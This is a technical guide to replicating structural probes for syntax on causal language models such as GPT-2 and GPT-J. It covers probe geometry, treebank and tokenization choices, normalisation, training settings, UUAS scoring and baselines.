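# Replicating structural probes for syntax on decoder-only language models

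## What a structural probe measures, and why causal models test it

A structural probe is a method for recovering a sentence's grammatical structure from the vectors that a language model computes for its words. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the method and applied it to the English language models ELMo and BERT. The probe is a single matrix that maps each word's vector to a point in a new space. Training adjusts the matrix until the squared distances between the points approximate the distances between the words in the sentence's parse tree. If the approximation also holds on sentences outside the training set, the model's vectors encode the tree in a form that a linear map can extract.

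ELMo and BERT compute a word's vector from the words on both sides of it. GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama and Mistral are causal models, in which a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it. The 2019 result does not show whether a probe can recover the same trees from a causal model's vectors.

### Dependency trees and tree distance

In a dependency tree, every word except the root links to one other word, its head. The root is usually the main verb. Each link points from head to dependent and has a label, such as "subject". The lecture slides *Probing for Structural Representations in Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) use the example "The cat chases the mouse". The root is "chases", "cat" depends on it as subject and "mouse" as object, and each article depends on its noun.

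The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Cat" and "chases" are 1 apart, "cat" and "mouse" 2, the first "The" and "mouse" 3, and the two articles 4. A full table of these distances is enough to rebuild the tree, except for the directions and labels of its links, because the pairs at distance 1 are exactly the linked pairs. A probe's estimates are never exact whole numbers, so researchers instead compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. Prim's algorithm can find this tree by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link between a word in the tree and a word outside it.

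Tree distance often differs from linear distance, the number of positions between two words. Hewitt's introductory post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are adjacent in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are six positions apart but directly linked. The post also uses this sentence to explain why a model trained only to predict text might learn to encode syntax. The sentence is far more likely to be followed by the chef stocking up and returning to the restaurant than by the chef leaving for another store because this one has no food. Which continuation is more likely depends on whether "was out of food" describes the chef or the store.

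Distances don't capture all of the grammar. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same distance between every pair of word positions, although the subject and object are swapped.

### Hidden states, bidirectional encoders and causal models

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. A stack of layers then revises those vectors. BERT and all the causal models named above are transformers. Each transformer layer contains an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. BERT-base has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024.

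Researchers fit a new matrix at each layer, so a probe score describes one layer of one model. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) treat each token's vector as a running total, called the residual stream, that every attention and feed-forward step adds to. They fit probes at 26 points along that stream in BERT-base, including the twelve layers that Hewitt and Manning numbered.

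In a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, each token can attend to the whole sentence, so the hidden state of "cat" can reflect the verb that follows. A causal model learns by predicting the next token, so a mask blocks attention to later tokens. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* mentions this difference only in a footnote and groups GPT-2 with BERT as a source of contextual vectors.

In "The cat chases the mouse", "The" depends on "cat", so their tree distance is 1. In "The cat food spilled", both words depend on "food", so their distance is 2. A causal model has the same hidden states for "The" and "cat" in both sentences, because the text up to that point is identical. A structural probe therefore predicts the same distance both times and is wrong at least once. BERT also uses the words that follow, so its hidden states for the pair can differ between the sentences. The spanning tree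 from a causal model may still be correct for both sentences, provided that the probe places "food" closer to each of the two words than they are to each other.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) focuses on BERT for a related reason. Its method tracks how syntax trees develop from layer to layer once the whole sentence is available, and it cannot capture how a parse grows word by word in a model such as GPT-2. The study still reports GPT-2 results in an appendix, since the probe can be fitted to a causal model's vectors, but the resulting score is hard to interpret.

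### The probe

Let h_i be the hidden state of word i at a chosen layer, a vector of m numbers, and let B be a matrix with k rows and m columns. The predicted distance between words i and j is

d(i,j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

The probe computes d(i,j) by subtracting one hidden state from the other, multiplying the difference by B, and summing the squares of the k resulting numbers, where k is the probe rank. Training changes only B, not the language model, to bring d(i,j) closer to the true tree distance for all pairs of words in each sentence of a treebank, a corpus of parsed sentences. At rank 64 on BERT-base, B has 64 × 768 = 49,152 adjustable numbers, and the same matrix is used for every sentence.

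Distances between whole hidden-state vectors reflect word meaning, topic and position as well as syntax, so the probe uses the matrix B to select the directions along which distances track the tree. B defines a new inner product on the model's vector space, with BᵀB as its matrix. The hypothesis being tested is that one such inner product works for all sentences and all word pairs.

This is a much stricter hypothesis than "the model has information about syntax". Hewitt and Manning conceded that a deep neural network in place of B would almost certainly parse more accurately. Their reviewers noted that a probe could instead predict each word's head directly, as many parsers do. Hewitt and Manning kept to distances because distance is a global property of the space, so the probe has to place every word correctly relative to all the others, even those many links away. Distances also avoid some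 arbitrary conventions, such as whether an auxiliary or the main verb counts as the head.

Because the probe is strict, it can give a low score to a causal model that does encode trees, if the encoding is non-linear or uses directions that change from one sentence to the next. A high score shows that trees can be recovered from the hidden states, but not that the model uses them when it predicts text. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) restate this point for probing in general in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review of research on syntax in transformers.

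A second probe predicts depth, the number of links between a word and the root. Its matrix B is trained separately so that the squared length ‖Bh_i‖² approximates each word's depth, which is 0 for "chases", 1 for "cat" and 2 for "The". When two words are linked, the deeper one is the dependent, so depth supplies the link directions missing from distance.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice. They suggested that the gradients of the training loss might explain why, but left the question open. Squaring doesn't affect the final scoring step, because it preserves the order of the distances and therefore the minimum spanning tree. It does affect which target distances the probe can match during training.

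Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, supplied a geometric explanation. Consider the three-word chain The – cat – chases, with tree distances of 1, 1 and 2. Put the root "chases" at the point (0, 0). Take one unit step to reach "cat" at (1, 0), then one unit step at a right angle to the first to reach "The" at (1, 1). The squared distances are then:

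- "cat" to "chases": 1² + 0² = 1
- "The" to "cat": 0² + 1² = 1
- "The" to "chases": 1² + 1² = 2

All three equal the tree distances exactly. The ordinary distance from "The" to "chases" is √2, about 1.41, which falls short of 2.

The same construction works for any tree. Each link gets its own unit vector, orthogonal to all the others. The root is at the origin, and every other word is at its head's position plus the vector of the link between them. Moving along the tree from one word to another adds or subtracts the vector of each link on the path exactly once, so if the path has L links, the difference between the two positions is ±e₁ ± e₂ ± … ± e_L. Because the vectors are orthogonal, the cross terms in the squared length of this difference vanish, leaving 1 + 1 + … + 1 = L. This is Pythagoras' theorem in L dimensions, which is why Coenen and colleagues call the arrangement a Pythagorean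 embedding.

Without the square, only chains can be fitted exactly, since their words can sit at equal intervals along a straight line. "The cat chases the mouse" is a chain. In "The cat quickly chases the mouse", however, "chases" has three direct neighbours: "cat", "mouse" and "quickly". Each must lie 1 from "chases" and 2 from each of the others. For "cat" and "mouse" to be 2 apart, "chases" must lie exactly halfway between them on a straight line. It must also lie halfway between "cat" and "quickly", for the same reason. That puts "mouse" and "quickly" on the same point, although the tree requires them to be 2 apart. The same contradiction arises in every branching tree, because at least one word has three or more neighbours.

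Coenen and colleagues extend the argument to other exponents and find that 2 is the smallest that allows an exact fit for every tree. For any exponent below 2, an exact fit is impossible if a word has enough dependents. For exponents above 2, an exact fit always exists, but the researchers knew of no simple description of its shape.

An exact embedding of an n-word sentence takes n − 1 dimensions, one per link, so a rank-64 probe has enough dimensions for sentences of up to 65 words. The theorem establishes that a suitable arrangement of points exists for every tree, but not that any trained model produces one. Coenen and colleagues make this more plausible by noting that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so a model could come close to the ideal arrangement without precise coordination between links. They found only a loose match in layer 16 of BERT-large.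 A direct link should have a squared length of 1 after the probe's transformation, but the average ranged from about 1.2 for some types of relation to about 2.5 for others.

The choice of Euclidean space is an assumption. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* argues that there is no strict evidence for it, and proposes a curved space in which trees fit more naturally.

### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested on the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed newspaper text, after converting its parses to the Stanford Dependencies format. Their main score was the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true tree links that the predicted tree contains. They also reported the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and how often the depth probe identified the root.

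| Source of the word vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain, no model | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Decaying average of ELMo layer 0 | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on ELMo layer 0 | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
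| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The top four rows are baselines. The linear chain links each word to the next and recovers almost half of the true links, because many English dependencies join neighbouring words. A UUAS of 50 is therefore barely better than this baseline. ELMo's layer 0 encodes each word from its spelling alone, without context or position, and scores well below the chain. The decaying average blends the layer-0 vectors of the whole sentence, with weights that halve at each step away from the word.

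The untrained recurrent layer is the most informative baseline. It has the same dimensions as the trained ELMo but random weights, so it mixes context but has learned nothing from text. Its score of 59.8 is 11 points above the chain's, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. ELMo's layer 1 scores 17 points higher than the untrained layer. Since the two layers have the same capacity, that margin is the best evidence in the table that the trees come from the language model's training rather than from fitting the probe.

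The scores in the table come from a square B, with as many rows as the hidden state has dimensions. Hewitt and Manning varied the rank separately and found no further gain beyond 64 or 128, and Vigneaux and colleagues followed that result in fixing it at 64. The best layer depends on the measure. In BERT-large, layer 15 gives the higher UUAS and layer 16 the higher distance correlation. Both baselines that mix in context use words to the right as well as the left, so neither is a fair control for a causal model without modification.

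### What a replication on causal models has to settle

Research on syntax in transformers has relied heavily on BERT. Of the 337 articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 59% study only bidirectional models, 28% study only causal ones, and 13% compare the two. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the individual results, and BERT with its variants accounts for 58%. More recent work mostly uses causal models, but most of the evidence about recoverable trees still comes from bidirectional models, which process whole sentences.

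Researchers already use the probe to measure causal models. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a way to feed parse trees into an existing causal model. The paper fits structural probes to every layer of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 3,000 Penn Treebank trees, and cites higher UUAS in the lower and upper layers as evidence that the method changed the models' internal geometry. This comparison is reasonably safe because it uses the same data and probe across variants of the same model. Comparing Llama with BERT is harder because their hidden states can contain different information.

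The basic question is whether causal models score as well as bidirectional encoders. Equal scores would suggest that learning to predict text produces tree-like geometry even without access to later words. A lower score for causal models would be ambiguous. They might encode less syntax, or they might encode as much as the preceding words allow but be scored against a tree that depends on later words. Differences in size, training data and tokenizer also complicate the comparison. Vigneaux and colleagues ran the same procedure on three encoders (BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3-base and ModernBERT-base) and two causal models (GPT-2-base and GPT-J-6B), which at least removes differences in method.

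A replication also has to establish whether larger models score higher. In 2019 BERT-large beat BERT-base by 2.7 points. Causal models cover a far wider range of sizes, from GPT-2-base to models with billions of parameters. But B has one column for each dimension of the hidden state, so at a fixed rank a wider model needs a larger probe, and some of any gain could come from the probe's extra parameters.

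The conclusion may still depend on the probe itself. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that structural probes are more likely to link words that are closer together in the sentence, regardless of the grammar. It also found that the probes recover links far more accurately than the linear chain or the models' untransformed vectors, so this bias does not explain the whole score. But the bias may affect some models more than others, and so may the assumption of a linear map into Euclidean space. If a different probe reversed the order of BERT and GPT-2, the original ranking would be poor evidence about which model encodes more syntax.

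## Choosing a treebank and extracting word vectors from a causal model

Before training a probe, a researcher has to choose a set of trees to fit it to and turn the model's hidden states into one vector per word. The choice of trees alone can change a probe's score by 3 or 4 points, more than the 2.7-point gap between BERT-large and BERT-base in 2019.

### Three sets of trees

Recent studies of causal models differ in the text and parse trees they use. Vigneaux and colleagues used the same newspaper text and Stanford Dependencies as Hewitt and Manning. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, kept the Penn Treebank's sentences but parsed them automatically with Stanza, which follows a different annotation scheme, Universal Dependencies (UD). Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, used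 UD-EWT, a corpus of weblogs, newsgroup posts, emails and reviews.

| Study | Text | Scheme | Origin of the trees | Training / development / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigneaux and colleagues | Newspaper | Stanford | Rule-based conversion of the treebank's phrase-structure parses | Sections 02–21 / 22 / 23 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Newspaper | UD | Stanza | 39,831 / 1,700 / 2,416 sentences |
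| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Web | UD | Human annotators | 11,827 / 1,851 / 1,869 sentences |

Stanford trees allow a direct comparison with the 2019 scores. Stanza can parse any sentence. Agarwal and colleagues also tested their probes on BLiMP, a benchmark of template-generated sentences, and used Stanza to get the same kind of tree for both corpora. UD-EWT has hand-annotated UD trees and more varied writing. Diego-Simón and colleagues dropped sentences containing email or web addresses, which left 15,547 of 16,622, so a replication without that filter has a slightly different test set.

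Scores do not transfer between these trees, partly because the schemes link different words. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues) gives the example "the dog has chased the cat from the room". In UD, "room" depends on "chased", and "from" depends on "room". In Stanford Dependencies, "from" depends on "chased", and "room" depends on "from". Ignoring direction, the two trees share seven of their eight links, so a probe that recovered the UD tree perfectly would score 87.5% against the Stanford tree. The training targets also differ, since the last "the" is 2 links from "chased" in UD and 3 in Stanford. Links like the Stanford one between "from" and "chased", which join a preposition to the word its phrase modifies, make up 91,893 of the 800,466 links (about 11%) in the training set of Vigneaux and colleagues.

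Kulmizev and colleagues measured how much the annotation scheme matters by changing only the trees, not the sentences or the probe. They compared UD with Surface-Syntactic UD (SUD), in which prepositions and auxiliaries are heads, on multilingual BERT and ELMo in 13 languages. Their probe combined distance with depth, so they could score directed links (UAS). On average, UAS was 3 points higher for UD than for SUD at BERT's layer 7 and 4 points higher for a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, the gap exceeded 10 points.

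The likely cause is tree height, the number of links from the root to the deepest word. English trees in UD-EWT have an average height of 3.48 under UD and 5.11 under SUD, and the languages whose trees gained the most height under SUD also tended to show the largest gaps (a correlation of 0.82). Conventional parsers trained on the two schemes scored almost the same, 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD, so SUD is not simply harder to learn. Stanford Dependencies treat prepositions as SUD does and auxiliaries as UD does, and Kulmizev and colleagues tested no causal model. Their figures therefore indicate how large a scheme effect can be, but they are not a basis for converting a GPT-2 score from one treebank to another.

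The text also matters. The newspaper training set has about 20 scored links per sentence, while UD-EWT sentences average about 15 words, even counting punctuation. Kulmizev and colleagues found that accuracy fell as sentences grew longer, so UD-EWT's shorter sentences may make it easier. Its smaller size probably matters less, because average accuracy barely changed when they cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences.

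When Stanza's automatic parse attaches a phrase to the wrong word, a probe loses credit for finding the correct link and gains credit for repeating the mistake. UUAS on such trees therefore measures agreement with Stanza, and checking a sample of test sentences by hand would show how far that differs from accuracy.

The annotation scheme also limits what a probe can be used to test. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether their probes linked a subject to the verb that agrees with it. In "the plays have alarmed", the agreeing verb is "have", but UD links "plays" to "alarmed". Removing such cases left 236 of 1,000 test pairs in one set and 345 of 1,000 in another.

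Researchers can catch a treebank mistake before running any language model by counting the dependency links. Excluding punctuation and the root, Vigneaux and colleagues list 800,466 links for training, 33,686 for development and 47,332 for testing. The linear-chain baseline is another check, since its score depends only on the trees. Hewitt and Manning's chain scored 48.9, and a clearly different score on supposedly identical data points to a different conversion or treatment of punctuation.

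### Natural text and token alignment

The Penn Treebank splits "can't" into "ca" and "n't", puts punctuation marks in separate tokens, and replaces brackets with codes such as "-LCB-". Joining these tokens with spaces produces a sentence unlike most of the text a language model saw in training. In a causal model, each of these differences can change the hidden states of every later token.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, dealt with this by undoing the treebank's conventions before they passed sentences to RoBERTa, a bidirectional encoder. They then matched the model's tokens to the treebank's words character by character. Vigneaux and colleagues extended the method to causal models:

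1. The tokenizer reports which characters of the natural sentence each model token covers.
2. A Levenshtein alignment, which finds the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another, matches those characters to the treebank's version of the sentence.
3. Each treebank word receives a weighted average of the vectors of the model tokens that share characters with it.

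The weights matter when the tokenizer and the treebank split a word in different places. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "can't" into "can" and "'t", while the treebank splits it into "ca" and "n't". If the weights are proportional to the number of shared characters, "ca" receives the vector for "can", and "n't" receives one third of the vector for "can" plus two thirds of the vector for "'t".

An alignment error typically gives a word its neighbour's vector and may also shift every later word in the sentence. These errors occur mostly in sentences with contractions, brackets or quotation marks, so comparing the UUAS of those sentences with that of plain sentences can reveal them. A reasonable overall score is weak evidence that the alignment is right. In a causal model, a shift to the right gives each word the next word's vector, and the extra word of context in that vector could even raise the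 score.

### Words split into several tokens

When a tokenizer splits a word, Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest averaging the vectors of the pieces, and cite Hewitt and Manning for the practice. In BERT, every piece's vector can contain information from the whole word, but in a causal model only the last piece's vector can. If a tokenizer splits "unlocked" into "un", "lock" and "ed", a plain average gives two thirds of the weight to vectors that the model computed without access to the whole word.

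This seems to favour taking the last piece alone, but averaging may also have an advantage. The last piece may mostly reflect a suffix such as "ed", while an earlier piece such as "lock" may carry more information about the word's meaning and the kinds of phrase it combines with. Because the probe is linear, it maps the average of the pieces' vectors to the average of their mapped points. Averaging therefore works if that average falls in the right place relative to the other words, whereas taking the last piece depends on where the final point falls.

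Trying both pooling rules takes little extra compute, since one pass through the model yields all the vectors and only the probe needs retraining. The researcher should then score links between single-token words separately from links with a split word. If averaging lowers scores, the drop should appear mainly in the links with split words. Averaging could also distort comparisons between models, because a tokenizer that splits more words would lower its model's score for reasons that have little to do with syntax. Agarwal and colleagues compared 32 models without stating a pooling rule, so readers cannot judge how much this affected their scores.

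The first word of a sentence needs a separate check. If the first token's hidden state is many times longer than the others, the probe may place that word far from all the rest. The spanning tree would still attach the word, but where it did so would depend on small differences between very large distances. These pairs would also produce the largest training errors and could make the matrix B fit other words less well. B can remove the problem if the excess length lies in a few fixed directions. Some tokenizers, including Llama's, add a marker at the start of the text by default, in which case the marker may have the unusual vector instead of a treebank word. Plotting the average length of the hidden states by position and recomputing UUAS without the first word's links would show whether the effect matters for a given model.

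### Before or after the feed-forward step

In GPT-2, each layer updates a token's vector x in two steps:

a = x + Attention(LN(x))

x′ = a + FeedForward(LN(a))

LN is layer normalisation, and the attention step also uses the normalised vectors of earlier tokens. A researcher can read the vector after attention (a) or after the feed-forward step (x′). Diego-Simón and colleagues read it at the layer's output, x′, which is the usual choice and makes results easier to compare. Vigneaux and colleagues read GPT-2 at both points and found the highest development score at their checkpoint 16, which comes after attention in the eighth layer. A study that read only layer outputs would have missed that peak, though it might have found nearly the same score at an adjacent checkpoint.

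GPT-J computes attention and feed-forward from the same normalised input and adds both results at once, so there is no intermediate vector to read. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore had 26 reading points for GPT-2's 12 layers but 29 for GPT-J's 28. Picking the best of many points slightly favours the model with more points per layer. Using only layer outputs for both models would avoid this.

Layer numbering often causes confusion. Hewitt and Manning's layer 7 of BERT-base is checkpoint 15 for Vigneaux and colleagues, who count the raw embeddings as checkpoint 0. A replication should state whether "layer 0" means the embeddings or the output of the first layer.

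### What the probe can absorb of layer normalisation

BERT normalises the running vector after each addition. GPT-2 normalises only the copy it feeds into the next step, so the running vector can grow without limit. Reading the same point in both models therefore gives normalised vectors from BERT and unnormalised ones from GPT-2.

For a vector u, layer normalisation computes

LN(u) = γ ⊙ (u − μ(u)1) / σ(u) + β

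where μ(u) and σ(u) are the mean and standard deviation of u's coordinates, 1 is a vector of ones, and the model learned γ and β in training. The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Vigneaux and colleagues worked out which of these operations could affect a structural probe. Let P be the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector. The difference between two normalised vectors, after the probe's transformation, is

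B(LN(x_i) − LN(x_j)) = B · diag(γ) · P · (x_i/σ_i − x_j/σ_j)

The shift β has cancelled. The gain γ and the centring P are the same for every token, so a probe trained on unnormalised vectors can learn the product B · diag(γ) · P as its own matrix. No fixed matrix can reproduce the remaining step, division by σ, because σ varies from token to token. Suppose two tokens have centred vectors v and 3v. Normalisation makes them identical, so the distance between them is 0. Without normalisation, their squared distance is ‖2Bv‖², which the probe can bring to 0 only by discarding the direction v for every token.

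Llama and Mistral use a simpler normalisation without centring or a shift. The same argument applies to them, and the probe can absorb everything except the rescaling of each token.

In GPT-2-base the rescaling made almost no difference. Unnormalised vectors gave a peak development UUAS of 0.7755 at checkpoint 16, and normalised ones gave 0.7741 at checkpoint 15, a gap of about 47 of the 33,686 development links. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe per checkpoint, so they could not tell this gap from variation between training runs. Averaged over all checkpoints, normalised vectors scored 0.005 lower. The difference exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest checkpoints, where the unnormalised vectors grow sharply. Either convention works for finding GPT-2's best score, but a curve over all layers should be labelled with the one used. The result may not hold for larger models whose vectors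 vary more in length. Software may also return the last layer's vectors with the model's final normalisation already applied, which would mix the two conventions in a single curve.

### Subtracting the word embedding

Agarwal and colleagues changed the vectors in another way. Before training a probe at layer ℓ, they replaced each word's hidden state h_i^ℓ with

h_i^ℓ − h_i^0

where h_i^0 is the word's embedding before any context enters. Their aim was to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning. A probe on ordinary hidden states can exploit word identity, for example by learning that "the" usually has no dependents, without any help from the rest of the sentence.

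In a model such as GPT-2, subtracting the embedding leaves only what the layers have added to it. The result still carries some information about word identity, because those additions also depend on the word. In an encoder that normalises after every addition, such as RoBERTa, the embedding is no longer a separate term, so subtracting it has a different effect. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same formula to both kinds of model.

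GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding before the first layer, whereas GPT-J handles position inside attention. If GPT-2's h_i^0 includes that position vector, subtracting h_i^0 removes a direct cue to word order from GPT-2's vectors but no comparable cue from GPT-J's.

Hewitt and colleagues proposed a different way to discount the embedding. In conditional probing, one probe receives the embedding together with the hidden state, and another receives the embedding with zeros in place of the hidden state. The gain in performance measures what the hidden state adds. Applied to a structural probe, the predicted distance would be

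d(i,j) = ‖B₁(h_i^ℓ − h_j^ℓ) + B₂(h_i^0 − h_j^0)‖²

Setting B₂ = 0 gives the ordinary probe, and B₂ = −B₁ gives the version with subtraction. The conditional probe can learn either of these or something in between, but it has twice as many parameters. Hewitt and colleagues showed that the treatment of embeddings can change comparisons between layers, though they tested linear classifiers, not structural probes. When the classifiers predicted dependency labels from ELMo, layer 1 beat layer 2 by 0.18 bits under the usual baseline and by 0.13 bits under conditional probing.

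A UUAS from Agarwal and colleagues is therefore not directly comparable with one from Vigneaux and colleagues, even for the same GPT-2 model and the same sentences, because the trees differ, one group subtracted the embedding, and the probe ranks were 256 and 64. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) ran the original probe on GPT-2 with Penn Treebank data in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, and described no subtraction. Agarwal and colleagues report that their results for the smallest and largest GPT-2 closely match those scores. This makes a gross error in their procedure unlikely, but it does not prove that subtraction is harmless, since a loss from one difference in method could offset a gain from another. Training probes with and without subtraction on the same trees, at the same rank, would isolate its effect.

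## Training the probe, scoring it and setting baselines

Once each word has a vector, the next steps are to fit the probe with a short optimisation and score it by counting correct links. Published replications differ in both steps and in their baselines. The baselines matter most, because a probe can recover many links from word order and word identity alone.

### The loss and the training settings

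Training searches for the matrix B that minimises

L(B) = Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_i,j |t(i,j) − d(i,j)|

Here s runs over the training sentences, n_s is the number of words in sentence s, t(i,j) is the true tree distance between words i and j, and d(i,j) is the probe's squared distance. The inner sum includes both (i,j) and (j,i), so code that counts each pair of words once will give half the loss for the same probe.

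Dividing by n_s² stops long sentences from dominating the loss. A 40-word sentence has 1,560 ordered pairs and a 10-word sentence has 90, so without the division the longer sentence would count about 17 times as much. Using the absolute error limits the influence of badly placed words, since an error of 4 counts four times as much as an error of 1, rather than sixteen times as it would if squared.

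Three recent replications use this loss, apart from constant factors, but train the probe very differently:

| Setting | Vigneaux and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues | *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe rank | 64 | 256 | Not reported |
| Optimiser | Adam | AdamW | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.001, cut tenfold when development loss stops improving | 0.0001, with warm-up and linear decay | 0.005 |
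| Sentences per batch | 20 | 32 | 200 |
| Maximum epochs | 40 | 300, stopping after 50 without improvement | 30 |
| Where the probe reads | Every extracted checkpoint | Every layer | Layer 16 |

The number of epochs, or passes through the training sentences, is a poor guide to the amount of training. With roughly 40,000 sentences, the settings of Vigneaux and colleagues allow about 80,000 updates to B, and those of Agarwal and colleagues allow about 373,000. The third study has 11,827 training sentences in batches of 200, which gives 60 updates per epoch and 1,800 in total, but its learning rate is much higher, so the probe may still have converged. Anyone who copies these settings to another model should plot the development loss to check that it has levelled off, because an undertrained probe would make the model look worse than it is.

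Raising the probe's rank adds more parameters when the model's hidden states are wider. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a rank-64 probe has 262,144 parameters and a rank-256 probe has 1,048,576. Hewitt and Manning found that scores stop improving at rank 64 or 128, but they tested ELMo and BERT, whose hidden states are at most a quarter as wide. Training probes of several ranks on one layer would show whether their finding holds for a larger causal model.

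Using the same settings for every model keeps the procedure constant, but those settings may suit some models better than others. For example, the scale B needs depends on the length of the hidden-state vectors, which varies widely between models. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, instead ran ten random trials per model, varying the learning rate, the rank and the amount of dropout, which randomly switches off part of the input during training. Such tuning makes the comparison fairer, provided that every model gets the same number of trials and the settings are chosen without using the test set.

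### A worked example

The distances in this example are invented. In "The cat near dogs sleeps", the true links are The–cat, cat–sleeps, cat–dogs and near–dogs. Suppose a trained probe predicts these squared distances:

| Pair | True distance | Predicted distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The–cat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The–near | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| The–dogs | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| The–sleeps | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
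| cat–near | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| cat–dogs | 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| cat–sleeps | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| near–dogs | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| near–sleeps | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| dogs–sleeps | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The errors add up to 4.0. Each pair counts twice, so the sentence contributes 8.0/25 = 0.32 to the loss.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* finds the minimum spanning tree with Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the pairs from shortest to longest and accepts each one unless it would close a loop. It gives the same tree as Prim's algorithm when no two distances are equal. Here it accepts four links:

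1. near–dogs (0.8)
2. The–cat (0.9)
3. dogs–sleeps (1.2)
4. cat–dogs (1.3), which joins the two groups and completes the tree

Three of the probe's four links are correct, so its UUAS is 3/4, or 75%. Its one error is linking "sleeps" to the adjacent noun, "dogs", instead of to its subject, "cat". A baseline that links each word to the next gives The–cat, cat–near, near–dogs and dogs–sleeps. Two of these are correct, so the baseline scores 50%.

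The loss can fall without the tree improving. If the prediction for cat–sleeps improved from 1.9 to 1.25, the loss would fall to 0.27, but cat–sleeps would replace cat–dogs in the tree and UUAS would stay at 75%. If the prediction for dogs–sleeps improved from 1.2 to 1.95 instead, the loss would fall to 0.26 and every link would be correct.

The loss and UUAS diverge because most pairs of words are not linked in the tree. A 21-word sentence has 210 pairs and only 20 links, so the loss depends mainly on unlinked pairs. Vigneaux and colleagues keep the version of the probe with the lowest development loss at each checkpoint, then pick the checkpoint with the highest development UUAS.

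### Averaging, punctuation and the choice of layer

A UUAS for a whole test set can be pooled over links or averaged over sentences. If c_s is the number of true links recovered in sentence s, and S is the number of sentences, the two versions are

pooled = Σ_s c_s / Σ_s (n_s − 1)

averaged = (1/S) Σ_s c_s / (n_s − 1)

Suppose a probe recovers all 4 links of a 5-word sentence and 21 of the 30 links of a 31-word sentence. Pooling the links gives 25/34, or 73.5%, while averaging the two sentences' scores gives 85%. Since accuracy tends to fall as sentences get longer, averaging will usually give the higher figure.

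Vigneaux and colleagues pool links across all sentences when they compute UUAS. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* scores each true link as 1 or 0. Averaging these scores over all links gives the pooled figure, and the scores are also easy to break down by type of link. Agarwal and colleagues define UUAS as the fraction of true links that appear in the predicted tree, but don't specify how they combine sentences. Reporting both the pooled score and the per-sentence average takes little extra work and makes results easier to compare with other papers.

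Scoring also needs a rule for punctuation. Vigneaux and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues leave it out of the score, while *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* describes no such step. A researcher who leaves it out should do so before computing the spanning tree, because a probe might link words through punctuation. In "lions, tigers", for example, it might link both nouns to the comma. Deleting the comma afterwards would leave the nouns unconnected, even if the probe had placed them close together.

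Excluding punctuation can also disconnect the true tree if a word depends on a punctuation mark. Vigneaux and colleagues add a link to reconnect it, but leave that link out of their counts for individual relations because it has no grammatical label. The neighbour baseline should treat punctuation the same way as the probe. If punctuation is scored, sentence-final full stops will lower the baseline, because they usually attach to a main verb several words back.

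Choosing the best layer on the same data used for the final score inflates that score slightly. Agarwal and colleagues chose each model's layer by its test UUAS, and Vigneaux and colleagues report peak scores on the development set they used to choose the checkpoint. The bias is probably small. For a UUAS near 78% on 33,686 development links, the standard error would be about 0.2 points if errors were independent, and somewhat more in practice because errors cluster within sentences. The bias is still enough to matter when two models differ by half a point. Choosing the layer on the development set and reporting that layer's test score avoids the problem.

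### Baselines without a trained language model

The lowest useful baseline is a random tree. A sentence of n words has n(n − 1)/2 word pairs, and a tree links n − 1 of them, so a random tree contains any true link with probability 2/n. The expected UUAS is 40% for a 5-word sentence but only 9.5% for a 21-word sentence. A test set with many short sentences therefore has a higher random baseline.

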